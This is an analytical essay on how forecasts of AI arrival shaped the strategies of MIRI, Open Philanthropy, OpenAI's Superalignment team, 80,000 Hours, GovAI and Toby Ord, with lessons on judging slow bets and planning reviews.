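Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky came to think that assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations.

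In 2016 MIRI added a machine learning agenda. MIRI said at the time that it was planning for a pessimistic case in which little time remained and AGI would be built on methods not much more principled than modern deep learning.

In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, staff gave AGI before 2035 a moderately higher probability than they had a year or two earlier, though they still thought a later date quite possible. They cited growing investment and AlphaGo, which had beaten the best Go players without any great conceptual advance. They concluded that AGI was more likely to resemble existing systems, and that existing AI companies would matter more because few new ones would have time to catch up.

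MIRI acted on the first conclusion by seeking closer ties with OpenAI and DeepMind. Its research was much less consistent with the second. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) records that MIRI cut back its machine-learning agenda, which had seemed less tractable than its other work. The new project that most excited its director, Nate Soares, aimed to find ways to build AI that didn't depend on the training methods behind deep learning. MIRI kept this work private, partly to avoid speeding up AGI.

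In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". MIRI gave it up partly because it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might come. Soares couldn't tell whether the team had executed it badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. MIRI had planned to reassess its exploratory research in autumn 2017, but took three more years to move its main effort elsewhere. Meanwhile, its annual spending rose from a planned $2.25 million in 2017 to over $7.4 million.

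By 2017, MIRI had evidence that it couldn't reliably predict its own progress. For both 2015 and 2016, it had forecast its progress in five research areas on a scale of 1 to 5. By its own grading, five of the ten forecasts were exactly right and four were off by two points or more.

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Most of its researchers answered a poll that autumn, and their median estimate was nine years until AGI. GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, but they already had short timelines. MIRI had also lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had been more receptive than it expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. MIRI thought its policy work was very unlikely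 to succeed, but more likely to than anything else.

One colleague disagreed, arguing that MIRI was better at research and would achieve more by persuading AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Events the next year supported the colleague's doubts about regulation. Politicians' interest in AI safety fell in 2024, and the US Senate forums that had encouraged MIRI led to no meaningful legislation that year.

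Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then became a New York Times bestseller (MIRI, 2025). MIRI says it is too early to be confident about the book's impact. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its $6 million appeal fell short until one donor gave $2.9 million, and that Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, added $10 million. The donations show that a few rich people value the work. By late 2026 the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development, but it is unclear whether MIRI had much to do with that.

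### Open Philanthropy's 10%

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (May 2016), who ran Open Philanthropy at the time (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He defined this as AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was only fairly confident in the 10%, but highly confident that a thorough investigation would yield an estimate of at least 1%.

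Karnofsky had little evidence. In the best survey available, researchers' median date for a 10% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2024 and their mean was 2034, but he suspected that they had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three fairly junior researchers who were his friends, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky committed more senior staff time to AI that year than to any other cause. He wrote that if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years were negligible, he would still have funded the area but given it a lower priority. The forecast also weakened the objection, which he had once taken seriously, that future AI would be too different for early technical work to help. He planned to spend heavily on training and supporting people, who might be useful even if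 their first projects weren't.

Karnofsky worried that he was listening to an echo chamber and that planning so far ahead might be futile. His team asked 35 AI researchers for their views and spoke to 25. They made a particular effort to include sceptics. They found less strong scepticism than they expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

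The training programme MATS is the clearest success. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS was a side project when it received its first $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, discloses that his wife works at MATS. Open Philanthropy also funded failures. It gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, the year MIRI abandoned its main project.

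In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) calls the 2016 view "very prescient". Progress since then makes 10% look too low, but Karnofsky's 20-year forecast runs until 2036. His decision would have been reasonable even if AI had stalled, because he thought the stakes were high enough to justify acting on a 10% chance.

Berger is more critical of what came later. Open Philanthropy committed only about $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, and he now thinks it moved too slowly. It had struggled to hire senior staff and was disappointed by its earlier technical grants. It was also late to notice that better models had made the research more productive. In the 2026 letter, Berger admits that each year he had half expected AI progress to slow, and that people with short timelines had predicted it much better than he did.

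### Superalignment's missing compute

In July 2023 OpenAI thought superintelligence might arrive before the end of the decade. It created a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and gave it four years to work out how to control such a system.

OpenAI also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over those four years. Because the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023, the team's share of the total would fall as OpenAI acquired more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and added 400 more by 2027, the team would have received 20 units out of 500, or 4%. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute. Quartz, summarising their account, adds that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

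Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months into the team's four-year effort. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI then folded the team into its wider research. Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman.

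The team never got to try its plan with the promised resources, so none of this shows that four years was too short or that OpenAI was wrong about when superintelligence might come. Nobody could have known in 2023 that the leaders would fall out, but people could have asked how outsiders would check that the team was getting its compute. Advocates who want companies to set aside compute for automated safety research should ask for regular published figures and an outside auditor.

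### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

By 2025 the staff of 80,000 Hours thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They decided to put nearly all new effort into helping people make AGI go well. They would keep existing articles on other causes online and still list some jobs outside AI on the job board, but would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI.

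The staff acknowledged that some readers would expect AGI later or think it less dangerous, and that others would think covering many causes worked better whatever happened with AI. They also acknowledged that the change would leave other causes more neglected, and called it a bet that might not pay off.

One critic wanted the careers service to launch its AI work under a new name, because nobody could quickly replace the trust and search traffic it had built over thirteen years. The critic added that if AI is five years away, the world needs experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, even if those experts don't believe the forecast. A staff member replied that the service had considered a separate website and might still build one. But the existing site didn't convey how urgent the staff thought AI was, the reply explained, and they had to decide how to use the people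 they had. The staff member agreed that nuclear and biological risks still mattered, and said that work on them counted where it would help AI go better.

Forecasts made since then support the belief that AGI could come by 2030. But it is too early to know whether the decision was right, because that depends instead on how many people it moved into useful AI work and how many good careers in other fields it prevented.

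### Slow bets that paid off

When Allan Dafoe and others set out to make AI governance a field, there was little sign that governments would want it. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the research organisation began ten years earlier on the premise, then speculative, that AI would probably transform the world in the coming decades. GovAI now plans a larger presence in Washington, and many governments compete to hire people from the field. If transformative AI had arrived in 2019, governments would have found hardly anyone in the field to hire.

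Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice* because he feared AGI might be too close. In the Forethought essay, he says people working on the biggest risks often tell him the book inspired them. This is weak evidence of the book's total effect, since readers who did nothing in response have no reason to tell him.

Ord published *The Precipice* in 2020 and ruled out writing a second book because he believed time was short. He estimates that a book takes five years to begin to have an effect, so one started in 2020 would have begun to have an effect around 2025, when AI policy was being fought over in several countries. The second book would therefore probably have been ready in time. He couldn't have known this in 2020, but he could have given the book less weight to account for the chance that it would be late, as he does now, instead of ruling it out.

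### How much the forecasts explain

| Decision | What the forecast changed | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 plans | It sought closer ties with leading AI companies sooner | It was already moving that way, and its staff had new ideas to try |
| MIRI's turn to the public | Technical research looked too slow | Its main project had failed, and the public was listening |
| Open Philanthropy's 2016 programme | AI became the top priority for senior staff time | Few other funders were interested, and the stakes were high |
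| Superalignment | The work got a four-year deadline | OpenAI was trying to build the systems that the team would have to control |
| 80,000 Hours' new focus | AI went from first among many causes to nearly the only one | It had ranked AI first since 2016 |
| AI governance and *The Precipice* | A decade or more seemed long enough for slow work | The founders and Ord cared about the subject and were good at it |

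Funding could instead explain MIRI's growth, though not its choice of research. In 2019 MIRI told supporters that large donations over the previous two years had helped it double its research team.

Open Philanthropy offers the best evidence that a forecast caused a decision, because Karnofsky wrote down what he would have done under a different forecast. In most of the other cases, the forecast made an organisation go faster or further in a direction it already favoured. A team that wants to be able to check whether its timeline affected its decisions should record now what it would do if it expected AI to arrive ten years later.

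### Learning from a few survivors

The successful slow bets are famous because they succeeded, so they don't show whether slow bets were worthwhile overall. Suppose 20 people each spent one unit of effort in 2016 trying to found a field or write an influential book, and two succeeded. If each success was worth 30 units, the group gained 60 units from 20 units of effort. If each was worth only 5, the group gained 10 and would have done better with quicker projects. The two successes would look much the same in either case. An overall assessment should also count MIRI's theoretical work, which was another slow bet.

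The failures are just as easy to misread. MIRI's private research might have had a one-in-ten chance of a breakthrough, in which case its failure wouldn't show that it was a mistake. It is also too early to judge AI safety as a whole, since nobody knows whether the most dangerous systems will turn out to be safe.

Several of the cases show that a good forecast isn't enough. MIRI was right in 2017 to take the possibility of AGI before 2035 more seriously, but it still spent three years on a project that failed. Open Philanthropy saw the importance of AI early but later spent too little on technical research. OpenAI gave its team a deadline but, according to its critics, didn't provide the compute needed to meet it.

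Funding people also seems to have stayed useful longer than funding a single plan. MATS and GovAI could change what they taught and studied as AI changed, while several of MIRI's researchers left when it dropped the work that suited them. These examples are only modest evidence, because organisations that trained people for jobs that never appeared would be hard to find now.

MIRI and Open Philanthropy were both watching AI closely, but each was slow to notice when a particular assumption had stopped being true. Both had planned reviews, so scheduling a review wasn't enough. MIRI could have decided in 2017 what result it needed by the end of 2018 to continue, and Open Philanthropy could have retested its low opinion of technical research with a few grants each time much better models came out. 80,000 Hours said in 2025 that it would look for signs that its new strategy was failing, but gave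 only general examples of these signs.
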